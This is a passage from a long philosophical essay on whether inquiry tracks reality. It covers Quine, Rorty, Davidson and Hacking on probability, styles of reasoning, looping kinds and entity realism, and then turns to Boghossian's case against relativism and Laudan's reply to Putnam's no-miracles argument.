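Willard Van Orman Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), attacked the division between truths that hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") and truths that depend on the world ("some bachelors are tidy"). He found that every attempt to define truth by meaning alone relied on some notion, such as sameness of meaning, that needed the same explanation. He also argued that we test beliefs against experience as a group. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for another unseen planet but found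 none, and Albert Einstein eventually replaced the laws. In both cases, the observations showed that something had to change but not what. Quine thought that any statement could be revised in this way, even a law of logic.

Rorty combined the two arguments against the theory of knowledge he attributed to Kant, which depends on separating what the world supplies from what the mind adds. Sellars had shown that nothing the world supplies counts as knowledge by itself, and Quine had shown that nobody can isolate the mind's contribution. Rorty concluded that "we understand knowledge when we understand the social justification of belief", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001). Neither Sellars nor Quine drew this conclusion. Rorty called his position epistemological behaviorism. It explains a claim's authority by "what society lets us say", rather than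 the reverse. On this view, a chemist's result counts as knowledge because she can defend it to people entitled to challenge it, and no further relation between her mind and the chemicals is needed.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Tartaglia grants that nothing comes to people already conceptualised, but something does come to them, or they would have nothing to talk about. Sellars's argument rules out single experiences as foundations for knowledge, but it still allows the world to count for or against groups of beliefs, for instance when predictions come true or fail. Astronomers once searched for a planet near Mercury, and agreeing that it existed could not have helped them find it.

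### Davidson against conceptual schemes

If minds add something to experience, different communities might add different things and end up with different realities. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, used translation to argue that nobody can make sense of this idea. If speakers of different languages can translate each other, we have no reason to think they have different conceptual schemes. A different scheme would have to belong to a language that cannot be translated into ours.

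Davidson rejected the two usual accounts of what would make such a thing a language and not just noise, which are that it organises experience or reality and that it fits them. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but nobody would know how to organise the closet itself without touching its contents. If two languages organise the same things, they have enough in common for translation to begin. As for fitting, a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so a different scheme would be one that is "largely true but not translatable".

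Davidson denied that we understand truth well enough, apart from translation, to make sense of that. He relied on a condition set by the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory account of truth for German, for example, has to yield results such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the right-hand side translates the quoted German sentence. Without translation, the condition can't be applied to a foreign language.

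The remaining case is partial failure, where two people share a good deal but not everything. Davidson's example is a friend who watches a ketch sail by and says "Look at that handsome yawl". (Both boats have two masts, and they differ in where the smaller one stands.) The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. A listener can decide only by assuming that most of what the friend believes is true. Davidson calls this assumption charity, by which he means a requirement of interpretation, not generosity. Without it, the listener couldn't work out either what the friend means or what he thinks. People can recognize a disagreement only if they agree about a lot else, and no principle settles whether they differ in their concepts or their opinions.

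Davidson applied this to Kuhn's incommensurability, remarking that Kuhn is brilliant at using the language spoken after a revolution to describe the world before it. He suggested that Kuhn's scientists might be "only words apart".

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there could be thoughts that no one could translate. He argued that people whose minds never developed past the age of nine would not understand much of what adults say, and that adults may likewise be unable to understand some cleverer creature. This is a fair objection to the view that nothing exists beyond what our language can describe. It is a weaker objection to Davidson's more careful conclusion that we could never be in a position to judge that somebody's concepts or beliefs were radically different from our own.

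The principle of charity also guarantees less than it seems to. Two experts could share the agreement it secures about boats, weather and prices, and still disagree about the question they are paid to answer. Tartaglia points out that a chess player and someone who has never seen the game conceptualise a chessboard differently, whether or not either has a conceptual scheme. Ian Hacking replied to Davidson that the differences worth studying are in which sentences can be true or false at all, and that translation doesn't reveal these differences.

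### Why models are not filters

Rorty rejected the idea that everyone sees reality through a filter of concepts and models, though many people who hold it would expect him to agree. To say that concepts filter reality is to suppose that there is an unfiltered reality behind them and to compare the two. This still treats the mind as a mirror of reality, only a less accurate one, and to make the comparison someone would have to step outside their own mind. Smith quotes a passage in which Rorty credits Davidson and Hilary Putnam with refusing to contrast the world with what the world is known as.

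Rorty had put the difficulty as a dilemma in an earlier essay, *The World Well Lost* (1972). If "the world" means stars, tables and trees, then nearly all our beliefs about it are true and nothing hides it from us. If it means something behind every description, no one can say anything about it, so it can't serve as a standard for anything.

Rorty can still accept that people filter things out in the ordinary sense. The radiologists who missed the gorilla overlooked something, and the researchers could say what it was because they had put it there. They compared the radiologists' description of the scan with a fuller one. The same goes for an expert who reads the benchmark scores and ignores the sales figures. Rorty does reject the idea that all descriptions together might leave out something that no description could supply.

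Davidson drew a different conclusion from the same argument. He thought that giving up the idea of conceptual schemes restores our "unmediated touch" with familiar objects, which make our sentences true or false, and that truth remains objective. Rorty instead wanted to drop the debate between realists and anti-realists.

### Causes, reasons and tools

Rorty never denied that there is a world or that it acts on people. David Rondel, in his *Introduction* to *The Cambridge Companion to Rorty*, quotes the best-known statement of Rorty's view: "The world is out there, but descriptions of the world are not." For Rorty, only descriptions can be true or false, and people make them.

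Suppose a chemist looks at a balance and comes to believe that her sample weighs twelve grams. Light from the display causes the belief, and with her training she could hardly avoid it. If a colleague asks how she knows, she will cite further claims instead of the light. She will say that the balance reads twelve and that she calibrated it on Monday, and the colleague can accept or dispute either claim. In this sense, Rorty can hold that the world causes beliefs without justifying them. This distinction also leaves him no reason to object to tracking, since something can track the world without having reasons, as a thermometer tracks temperature.

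In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Rorty accepted that the world can settle which of two sentences is true, such as "Red wins" or "Black wins". He thought it can't settle the choice between vocabularies, his term for whole ways of describing things. Once people have learned to talk about red, black and roulette, the wheel can cause them to believe that red has won, but it can't give them that way of talking. Likewise, he thought the world doesn't settle the choice between Aristotle's way of talking about motion and Newton's.

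Rorty saw vocabularies as tools that people judge by what they want to do with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that vocabularies no more represent the intrinsic nature of things than an anteater's snout does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* traces this view to Charles Darwin and describes talking as the way humans adapt, as other animals adapt by hibernating or hunting at night. A carpenter and a physicist describe the same table very differently, but Rorty thought it pointless to ask which description is right, just as it is pointless to ask whether a hammer is better than a saw without knowing the job.

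Rorty denied that this was relativism, though it sounds like it. A relativist says that a statement can be true in one conceptual scheme and false in another, but Rorty accepted Davidson's argument against such schemes. He called himself ethnocentric instead, meaning that people can argue only from the standards they have and that no neutral standpoint exists from which to show those standards are right. If someone rejected open discussion altogether, he would compare their two ways of life in detail and hope to make his own more attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the practical worry about relativism remains, since he has no argument that is bound to persuade such a person. Rorty accepted this and thought that nobody else had such an argument either, though Paul Boghossian, among others, has argued that they do.

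### Is anyone answerable to the world?

Putnam shared much of Rorty's dislike of the idea that knowledge mirrors reality, but thought Rorty had gone too far. Putnam held that whether a statement is warranted does not depend on whether most of a person's peers would say it is. Rorty replied in 1993 that warrant is a sociological matter, which an observer can determine by seeing how the person's peers receive the statement. He added that this is not a claim about truth, because a fully warranted statement can still be false.

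John McDowell objected in *Mind and World* (1994) that if the world only causes beliefs, it can excuse them but never justify them. If a tornado drops a woman back into a town she was banished from, she has an excuse for being there but no justification. McDowell thought that a mind whose beliefs were all merely caused in this way would not be thinking about anything. He proposed that experience already has conceptual content, so seeing that a tie is blue can itself be a reason to believe that it is.

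In a later paper, McDowell used the example of cold fusion, which two chemists in Utah claimed in 1989 to have achieved but other laboratories failed to reproduce. In McDowell's view, the claim that nobody has yet achieved it should be judged by whether anybody has, which is different from whether colleagues will accept the claim. Rorty could not see what practical difference this distinction would make. He thought a chemist trying to discover the truth would run the same experiments as one trying to justify her claim to every competent critic.

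Both of them seem partly right. After the experiments, the chemist has no further procedure for checking the result against reality. But she measures heat and counts neutrons even though polling her colleagues would be easier, and they demand those measurements because they too want to know whether fusion took place. Their demand makes little sense if only their approval is at stake.

Bernard Williams objected that Rorty's view might undermine scientists' motivation. Scientists put up with years of tedious work because they think they are finding out how things are. If Rorty persuaded them that they weren't, they might stop, and science would lose the usefulness he valued. But Rorty's picture of science leaves them plenty to care about, since he thought science was good at prediction and control and admired its habits of open discussion. Tartaglia writes in *Technology and Rorty's Cultural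 Politics* that Rorty also thought a pragmatist culture was worth trying, partly because the consequences that enemies of the Enlightenment feared from giving up God never came about.

The dispute is partly empirical, and nobody has tested it. Some of the physicists who developed quantum mechanics in the 1920s doubted that it described an underlying reality, yet they didn't lose interest in physics. But they still cared how the experiments came out, and that may be all Williams's argument requires.

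### Does the argument undermine itself?

Putnam also accused Rorty of trying to say that "from a God's-Eye View there is no God's-Eye View". If it is objectively true that there is no objective truth, the claim refutes itself. Rorty answered that he was making a proposal in what he called cultural politics, not claiming to have discovered anything about truth. He proposed that people stop talking about accurate representation and see whether they do better without it.

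Tartaglia thinks the answer ruins *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, part of which argues that earlier philosophers made mistakes about the mind. Suppose Rorty had decided that belief in immaterial minds was good for society. If he would then have defended the opposite theories, readers have no reason to trust his arguments. If he would not, he must have thought that there really are no such minds. Readers who learn that the arguments were only useful devices will feel tricked, because the arguments can persuade only those who already accept the conclusion.

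Rorty has a better defence than Tartaglia allows, because a person can argue from an opponent's premises without sharing them. Philosophers who believe that the mind mirrors reality also believe in valid argument. If Sellars and Quine show that this view fails by its own standards, those philosophers have a reason to give it up, whatever Rorty privately hoped to achieve.

Tartaglia's other objection is harder to answer. If someone calls a description useful, we can ask what it is useful for. Suppose the answer is that using it would reduce suffering. Either people would in fact suffer less, which sounds like an ordinary objective truth, or it is merely useful to say that they would, and we can ask again what saying so is useful for. Rorty can stop this regress by accepting as an ordinary truth that people would suffer less, without a theory of how the sentence represents the suffering. But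 then at least one statement is true for reasons unrelated to whether saying it is useful, so he can no longer replace the distinction between appearance and reality with one between useful and useless descriptions, as he sometimes proposed. Tartaglia suggests that Rorty could have had nearly everything he wanted by accepting objective truth about the physical world and denying it in morality, politics and art.

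### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to run short of them, took the bet with two colleagues. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put 200 dollars on each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more than 1,000 dollars ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. By 29 September 1990 their adjusted price had fallen by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for 576.07 dollars.

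If being wrong meant losing standing with one's peers, Ehrlich would not have been wrong. In the same year he won a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology.

Rorty can avoid this result if he keeps to his later view of truth. In 1982 he was still trying out James's idea that the true is what is good in the way of belief. Soon afterwards he followed Davidson and gave up defining truth. In a 1986 essay he listed the uses of the word "true", one of which is to caution people that a belief may be perfectly justified and still not true. That caution applies to Ehrlich's forecast that the metals would cost more. The forecast was true if and only if they did cost more, and they didn't, so Rorty can call it false as plainly as anyone else can.

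The case is harder when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose a clerical error in the inflation figures had convinced Simon, Ehrlich and every other economist that the metals had become more expensive. They would all have accepted Ehrlich's forecast, but it would still have been false, because the metals would have been just as cheap. Rorty can accept this too, and would add that people could discover the error only if somebody found reasons that persuaded a later audience. But if he accepts it, the truth about the prices does not depend on what any actual group lets anyone say, and his position is closer to Davidson's than his 1979 slogans suggest.

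Rorty's distinction between sentences and vocabularies helps clarify what Simon won. The bet settled one sentence, but not whether to think about the future in Ehrlich's terms, as a growing population pressing on fixed limits, or in Simon's, as human ingenuity finding substitutes. Katherine Kiel and colleagues calculated in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900, so the result depended heavily on the dates. Ehrlich could also say that metal prices are a poor measure of the damage he feared. Rorty would conclude that no result forces anyone to change vocabularies, and for a single bet this is correct. But people can't choose who wins, even when they choose the purpose and terms of the bet. Rorty himself valued science partly for prediction, and a vocabulary whose users lose a long run of such bets is a bad tool for that purpose.

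## Hacking: how categories and ways of reasoning come into being

Rorty thought the world can show that a sentence is false but can't settle which vocabulary people should use. He said much less about how people come to have their vocabularies. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking (1936–2023) studied this in particular cases, including probability, mental illness and laboratory physics. He called this work historical ontology, a name he took half playfully from the French thinker Michel Foucault. Ontology is the study of what there is, and Hacking was interested in things that nobody could think about, or be, before a certain date. Times Higher Education's *Gloves are like multiple personality* (2003) quotes his definition of the subject as "the ways in which the possibilities for choice, and for being, arise in history".

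### Probability before and after 1660

In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), Hacking argued that the modern idea of probability appeared around 1660. People had thrown dice for thousands of years, and in the sixteenth century Gerolamo Cardano had worked out some of the odds. But Hacking claimed that before then nobody had a single idea covering both how often a die shows a six and how strongly evidence supports a belief. A "probable" opinion was one that respected authorities approved of. Scholars separated knowledge, which they could demonstrate, from opinion, and they had no numerical scale between them.

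In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes when players abandon a game. In one of Pascal's examples, each of two players has staked 32 coins, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They stop when one has won two rounds and the other has won one. If they played another round and the leader won it, he would take 64. If he lost, the score would be level and he could fairly claim 32. So he is sure of 32 and has an even chance of the other 32. Pascal put an exact value on the unplayed round by giving the leader 32 plus half of the other 32, which is 48, and giving his opponent 16.

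Others soon applied this kind of arithmetic outside gambling. In the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole remarked that people who are terrified of thunder should consider how unlikely lightning is to kill them, as well as how bad it would be to die. Reijula (2021) writes in the encyclopedia entry *Hacking, Ian* that the new concept of probability opened up a range of degrees between knowledge and opinion. The concept also had two meanings, chance and degree of certainty, and still has both.

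It follows that people could not always make forecasts with numerical probabilities. A merchant in 1500 could have predicted that metals would cost more in ten years, as Ehrlich did in 1980, and his friends could have checked. But he could not have said that there was a 60% chance of it. He had no way to argue for 60% over 70%, and nobody could have shown that his figure was ten points too high. In Hacking's terms, the sentence was not yet a candidate for truth or falsehood.

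Even now it isn't obvious what would make such a sentence true. If the 60% describes a chance, like the bias of a coin, it is correct or incorrect whatever anyone believes. If it describes how certain the forecaster is, the price of copper in ten years can't refute it. To test her judgment, someone would have to collect many of her forecasts and check whether about six in ten of the events she rated at 60% happened.

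Some historians think Hacking overstated the break. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell argued in 1979 that ancient and medieval writers used "probable" in senses close to ours, and James Franklin showed in *The Science of Conjecture* (2001) that medieval lawyers graded evidence with some care. Hacking had allowed that many parts of the concept existed earlier. The criticism weakens his claim about the concept but not the consequence for forecasts, because the lawyers' grades were not numbers that anyone could derive or compare with a record of outcomes.

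### Styles of reasoning

Hacking later treated probability as one of several styles of reasoning, an idea he took from the historian A. C. Crombie. Ritchie (2023), in *Making Sense of Hacking*, lists six: mathematical proof, experiment, modelling by hypothesis, statistics, classification, and the explanation of things by their historical origins. Each style has a long period of scattered precursors before it "crystallizes", when people settle on a way of proceeding. Hacking uses Thales, in the sixth century BC, as a symbol of the mathematical style. Babylonians could calculate areas long before him, but they had no practice of proof, so in Hacking's view they could not have called a theorem about parallel lines true or false.

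A new style of reasoning brings new objects, new kinds of evidence and new sentences, all at once. Many sentences, such as "my skin is warm", do not need a style of reasoning, since anybody can tell whether they are true. Others become true or false only once people have a way of reasoning about them, and then, as Reijula explains, the world determines which they are. Kowalenko (2018), in *Scientific Styles, Plain Truth, and Truthfulness*, quotes Hacking's statement that scientific truths are "true, independent of what we think, or of how we discover them". Hacking did not think that Pythagoras's theorem became true when Greeks learned to prove it, only that the proof gave people a way to ask whether it was true.

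This is also Hacking's answer to Davidson, who had argued that a really different conceptual scheme would need a language we could not translate. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hacking admitted that he was defending a sort of conceptual scheme but denied that it was the sort Davidson had attacked. Davidson's target was a set of sentences that its speakers hold true, whereas a style is a set of techniques for finding things out. People who acquire a style can keep nearly all their old beliefs and still understand their neighbours, though they gain some sentences that their neighbours can't yet assess.

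Hacking's example of a style of reasoning that has died out comes from the sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus, who treated syphilis with mercury. Paracelsus reasoned that the metal is the sign of the planet Mercury, that the planet is the sign of the marketplace, and that people catch syphilis in the marketplace. Hacking thought that we can translate such claims but can't assert or deny them, because we don't reason from resemblances in that way. He seems right about the argument, which we would not know how to assess. He is less convincing about its conclusion, that mercury cures syphilis, since doctors today deny it.

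### Can anyone criticise a style from outside?

Kowalenko bases his objection on this weakness. Hacking wrote that a style "does not answer to any criteria except its own", and if so, outsiders could never catch its users in a mistake. But claims made within a style imply ordinary claims that anyone can check, such as that patients get better. Kowalenko grants that mercury may have helped with open sores, but it can also destroy the kidneys. He also argues that medieval demonology and magical thinking have every feature Hacking listed for a scientific style. So Hacking must either define "style" more strictly or admit that some styles are worse than others at finding things out.

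Hacking did not want a strict definition of a style. He thought styles have no essence, and he praised Crombie for pointing them out as an early naturalist might point out birds and bees. His own list of styles kept changing. At times he merged experiment and modelling into a single laboratory style, and he wondered whether computer simulation was becoming a new one. He left the term this loose even though it was supposed to explain which sentences can be true.

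Ritchie offers a better defence, arguing that scientific styles are distinctive because their users have techniques for keeping them stable. When mathematicians have doubts about proof, they prove more theorems, some of them about the limits of proof. Experimenters check their apparatus against their models, and vice versa. Demonologists would presumably find it harder to show that they have such techniques. But Ritchie concedes that classification and historical explanation are not stable in this way to the same degree, and that there may be grounds for dropping both, which would leave four styles.

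Hacking could have admitted that some styles of reasoning are worse than others without giving up as much as he feared. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain belongs to the statistical style, and people need that style to understand what the number means. But someone who has never heard of probability can still see whether it rained on Tuesday, count the wet days and report the total. Hacking could therefore keep his claim that styles create new candidates for truth. He would have to give up the claim that nobody can judge a style except by its own standards, but his account of probability never depended on it.

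### Multiple personality

Hacking went further in his work on the classification of people, where he thought that naming people can change them. A nominalist holds that our categories are names we apply, not divisions already present in nature. Hacking called the traditional version static nominalism and his own dynamic nominalism.

Hacking's most closely studied case was multiple personality. It was rare before the 1970s. Hacking (1992), in *Severals*, mentions some nineteenth-century anecdotes, a flurry of French cases after 1875 and a few American ones after 1900. One psychiatrist called the spread of cases from about 1972 an epidemic. Hacking described how it developed in *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books. A few psychiatrists diagnosed the condition in sensational cases, and more and more unhappy people began to show the symptoms. Patients had two or three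 personalities at first, but within a decade the average was 17.

Hacking explained the growth in multiple personality diagnoses by looking at five things together: the classification, the people classified, institutions, experts and knowledge. Doctors applied the classification to unhappy people, and institutions grew up around them, including clinics, an international society, weekend courses for therapists and afternoon talk shows. Experts in these institutions produced what passed for knowledge, in particular the theory that sexual abuse in early childhood caused the condition and that patients had repressed the memory. Therapists who believed this tried to draw out more personalities and buried memories, and patients supplied them. Doctors then came to expect these new symptoms. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for "splits" as there were gay bars, but he visited one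 in 1991.

Hacking used the term "looping effect" for cases in which experts classify people, the people change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification because it no longer fits. Psychiatrists eventually renamed multiple personality disorder "dissociative identity disorder" and stopped expecting patients to show several distinct personalities, and patients stopped showing them.

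Enthusiasts for the diagnosis of multiple personality say that people with the condition existed in 1955 and doctors missed them. Sceptics say that there were none in 1985 either. Hacking thought that there were none in 1955 and many in 1985, but he considered the argument pointless. He relied instead on a more modest claim that both camps can accept, that multiple personality was not "a way to be a person" in 1955 but had become one by 1985. By then, people experienced themselves as multiples and dealt with friends, employers and therapists accordingly.

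The history gives some reason to think that looping took place. Better detection could explain the rise from two or three personalities to 17, but the later decline is harder to explain that way, since doctors who had learned to detect something should not have lost the ability. Still, Hacking had no comparison group, and talk shows, therapy and the diagnosis spread together, so his evidence does not show how much each contributed.

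By contrast, Hacking thought it absurd to say that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950. Some children then regarded as retarded probably grew into adults with much the same traits as high-functioning autistic people today. But they could not think of themselves as autistic adults or campaign for others to leave them alone. The classification made a new way of living possible but did not produce the underlying condition.

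### Quarks, children and microbes

In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking distinguished "interactive kinds", which are classifications that interact with the people classified, from "indifferent kinds". Quarks are an indifferent kind because calling something a quark makes no difference to it. Plutonium is also indifferent, even though people make nearly all of it and it can kill them, because it has no awareness of how it is classified.

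The anthropologist Mary Douglas had already raised microbes as a difficulty. Doctors identify a microbe and attack it with drugs, it evolves resistance, and they have to revise what they know about it. Hacking replied that when microbes change, it is not because they are aware of what we are doing to them. Rachel Cooper and Muhammad Ali Khalidi later made similar objections, which Ortiz Bautista (2017), in *Making Up People and Styles of Scientific Reasoning*, summarises as the claim that looping is not unique to human kinds. Dog breeds, for example, seem to loop too. Breeders write down what a spaniel should look like and breed from the dogs that come closest, so the dogs change, and sometimes the written standard does too.

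Awareness of being classified is a weak basis for the distinction, because some of Hacking's own examples do not depend on it. Schools once put hyperactive children in bare classrooms with curtained windows, desks set far apart and a teacher in a plain black dress. Hacking pointed out that the classification could affect these children through the room and the routine, whether or not any child reacted to the word "hyperactive". But a breed standard also affects spaniels through what people do. Hacking could answer that the teachers knew about the classification, but breeders know about the breed standard too.

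Ortiz Bautista defends Hacking by saying that he was describing how the classification of people works, not deciding which classes have a basis in nature. Lambert (2006), in *Hacking and Human Kinds*, adds that Hacking was writing about only some kinds of people and did not claim that parents and farmers came into being through looping. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that looping separates the human sciences from the natural sciences. The change still happens differently in people, because a patient, unlike a spaniel, can read about her diagnosis, resent it, and join a movement to abolish it, as gay people did when psychiatrists treated homosexuality as an illness.

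Hacking also tried to support his view with an argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who said that people act intentionally "under a description". He concluded that if a description does not exist, neither do the intentional actions that fall under it. Adrian Haddock, in his review of *Historical Ontology*, objects that Anscombe meant something else, namely that a man who moves his arm, waves his hand and greets a friend does one thing that we can describe in three ways. Haddock seems to be right about Anscombe, but the looping effect does not depend on her argument. It is enough that a patient cannot set out to meet her other personalities if nobody has told her that she might have some.

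Lambert borrows a distinction from the philosopher Richard Boyd that is relevant to the claim that frames help to make the facts. A classification might make something true by definition, or it might cause a change in the world. Looping is the second kind, because a diagnosis alters a patient's behaviour much as a drug might. The changed behaviour is as real as any other, and researchers can describe it correctly or incorrectly.

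### Why spraying matters

Hacking was a realist about electrons. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he traced this view to an experiment in which physicists looked for free quarks, which would carry a fraction of an electron's charge. They suspended a tiny ball of very cold niobium, changed its charge in small steps and looked for a leftover fraction. When Hacking asked a friend how they changed the charge, the friend said that they sprayed the ball with positrons to increase the charge and with electrons to decrease it. From then on Hacking considered himself a realist, and Reijula quotes his slogan, "if you can spray them, then they are real".

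The argument behind the slogan is that experimenters use electrons as tools for investigating something else, rather than only inferring them from data. At Stanford, for example, physicists built a gun that fired electrons with their spins mostly pointing one way, to test whether a particular force distinguishes left from right. The gun's designers relied on what electrons do, and a merely convenient fiction would have been no use to them. Theories about what an electron ultimately is have changed several times and may change again. Hacking was therefore a realist about the entities that experimenters can manipulate, but much more cautious about the theories that describe them.

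Critics have replied that nobody can know they are spraying positrons without believing some theory about positrons. This is true, but the theory can be fairly modest, covering things like charge and mass, and physicists who disagree about deeper theories can share it. Axel Gelfert raised a harder case in 2003. Engineers create and steer "holes" in semiconductors, which are places in a crystal where an electron is missing. Holes pass the spraying test, yet few people would list them among the world's basic particles. Manipulation is good evidence that something exists, but the test doesn't cover things too distant to manipulate, even though people can have good evidence for them in other ways. Hacking once took an anti-realist view of some objects in astronomy, and Ritchie notes that he later backtracked.

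### Three disagreements about construction

In the 1990s physicists and sociologists quarrelled in public over whether scientific knowledge is a social construction. Hacking thought the underlying disagreement was about three old philosophical questions. He invited readers to score themselves on each from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most constructionist answer, and he published his own scores beside those he gave Kuhn.

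| Question | Constructionist answer | Hacking | Kuhn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency | An equally successful science could have developed without our present results | 2 | 5 |
| Nominalism | The structure we describe belongs to our descriptions, not to the world itself | 4 | 5 |
| Stability | Factors outside the science help explain why its results last | 3 | 5 |

The physicist Steven Weinberg argued against contingency on the grounds that we never find several valid sets of laws for the same phenomena. If physics could easily have developed differently, someone should be able to produce an example. Hacking's score of 2 puts him nearer to Weinberg than to Kuhn. Kuhn thought that nothing determined the outcome of a scientific revolution, although he saw the course of research between revolutions as fairly inevitable.

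The dispute over stability concerns why physicists still accept Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism after more than a century. Weinberg thought that the evidence and arguments explain this completely. The sociologist Bruno Latour pointed to the huge network of experts, instruments and earlier results that anyone who doubted the equations would have to challenge. Hacking quoted Alan Nelson's view that the dispute can never end, because one side can always find good reasons after the fact and the other can always find a gap that reasons did not fill. Hacking scored himself a 3 on stability, which was about the only score this view left him.

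Hacking's 4 for nominalism is compatible with his belief in the sprayed positrons if what exists is a separate question from whether the world comes already sorted into kinds and governed by laws. He could then accept the positrons and doubt the laws. Weinberg said that he differed from the relativists over the reality of laws of nature, not over objective reality. But Hacking was not entirely consistent, and he called his own scores "debilitatingly ambivalent". He also wrote, in a passage Haddock quotes, that "many categories come from nature, not from the human mind". One of his examples was planets, a category that astronomers had to redraw after Copernicus.

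### Where Hacking and Rorty part

Hacking comes close to Rorty in holding that the world settles which sentences are true only for people who have already learned to use them, as in Rorty's example of the roulette wheel. Neither had much patience with general debates about realism.

Rorty and Hacking disagreed about why a way of talking lasts. Rorty thought it lasts because it is useful and people can justify it to one another. Hacking looked more closely at laboratories, where experimenters have to bring their theories, their instruments and the behaviour of their materials into agreement. Their colleagues' consent can't substitute for the materials' behaviour. Even if the Utah chemists had persuaded every other chemist that they had achieved cold fusion, they would have had no fusion to use in the next experiment. Rorty could say that someone would eventually cite this failure as a reason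 in an argument. Hacking thought that being able to use something was already the best reason to believe in it.

Rorty gave much the same account of descriptions of atoms and descriptions of people, but Hacking thought the difference between them needs investigation case by case. A physicist's new description of the electron has to fit electrons that the description doesn't change, while patients may change over a few years to fit a psychiatrist's new description of them.

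## The case that inquiry can track reality

Rorty and Hacking both accepted that the world settles whether some sentences are true. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the philosopher Paul Boghossian argues that anyone who accepts less than this, and makes facts or good reasons relative to a community, cannot explain coherently what they mean. Even if relativism fails, scientists might still get nothing right, so defenders of objectivity also appeal to what science has achieved.

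### Can anyone state relativism coherently?

According to the Denver Journal, Boghossian's main objection to the view that communities construct facts is that contradictory claims could then both be facts. For example, the Utah chemists could have constructed the fact that cold fusion took place, and their critics could have constructed the fact that it did not.

A relativist can reply that fusion took place according to the Utah chemists and did not take place according to their critics. Boghossian then asks whether this longer statement is simply true or true only according to someone. If it is simply true, at least one fact is not relative to anybody, and it would be strange if that held for facts about chemists' opinions but not for facts about the neutrons in their apparatus. If it is true only according to someone, the relativist has to add another "according to", and then another,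 without end. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews judged the critique highly effective against a relativism inspired by Rorty, though Rorty denied that he was a relativist.

Relativism about justification is harder to dismiss, because people clearly use different standards of evidence. In *The Case against Epistemic Relativism* (2007), Boghossian divides it into three claims. The first is that there are no absolute facts about which evidence justifies which belief. The second is that people who say their evidence justifies a belief can be right only if they mean that it does so by the standards they accept. The third is that there are many rival sets of standards, none more correct than the others.

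His objection concerns what it means to accept a standard. One common standard is that if something looks a certain way in good light, a person is justified in believing it is that way. This seems to be a general claim about justification, and relativists hold that no such claim is simply true. They would therefore have to accept standards they consider untrue. They could say that a standard is incomplete, like the phrase "Tom is taller than", but nobody can accept a fragment of a sentence. Or they could treat standards as commands, such as "believe what you see", but a command requires a belief, and many standards only permit one.

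Gideon Rosen defended the use of commands in a paper also called *The Case against Epistemic Relativism* (2007). He suggested that a command is a standard of evidence, rather than of morals or manners, if the person would drop it if they found it unreliable. Boghossian replied that a reliable standard would then be more correct than an unreliable one, so the relativist would have to give up the third claim.

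Kusch, in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, answers on behalf of Barry Barnes and David Bloor, two Edinburgh sociologists of science. He says they claimed that every belief, true or false, has local causes that need investigating, and that no standard is free of history, but never that all standards are equally valid. Kusch also denies that people's standards are part of what they say. A sentence has a meaning only because a community has agreed on precedents for using it, but the sentence is not about the community. Wright (2008), in *Fear of Relativism*, had considered a version of relativism in which truth itself is relative to standards, and objected that those standards would need further standards to make them true. Kusch accepts this regress but thinks it is harmless, because it only means that people judge by precedents that earlier people settled in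 the same way.

Kusch's relativism seems coherent, but it allows some standards to be more reliable than others. Whether anyone can show this without relying on their own standards remains in dispute. Boghossian thinks people may rely on their own standards until they have a reason to doubt them, and Bloor replies that their opponents may do the same.

Both sides discuss Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who wrote in 1615 that in cases of doubt Scripture should decide whether the earth moves. Boghossian argues that Bellarmine must have had evidence for trusting Scripture. He adds that Bellarmine used his eyes to see that the moon was half full, so ignoring observation on other questions about the heavens would have been arbitrary. Kusch replies that it was not arbitrary, because the astronomy of the time had different laws for the heavens and nobody could observe the earth moving.

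Kusch seems to be right about the history, but the history supports Boghossian's conclusion. Bellarmine turned to Scripture because observation and proof had not settled whether the earth moves. In the same letter in which he did so, he accepted that if someone proved that it moves, theologians would have to reconsider their reading of the Bible. In 1728 James Bradley announced that the stars shift slightly over the year, as they should if the earth is moving. Bellarmine might have demanded a stricter proof, but this was relevant evidence by his own standards.

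### Success without truth

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument from the achievements of science in 1975, when he wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Realists in this sense argue that successful theories are roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can see, because their success would otherwise be an astonishing coincidence. The argument is strongest when a theory predicts something nobody expected, because its inventors cannot have adjusted it to fit the result.

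In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) replied with a list of twelve theories that were successful in their day but false, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of burning and the theory that heat is a fluid. Some of these successes were modest, but one meets Putnam's standard. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel presented a theory of light as waves in an ether, a substance supposed to fill all space. Siméon Poisson, who disbelieved the theory, showed that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. François Arago looked for the spot and found it, but physicists later gave up the ether.

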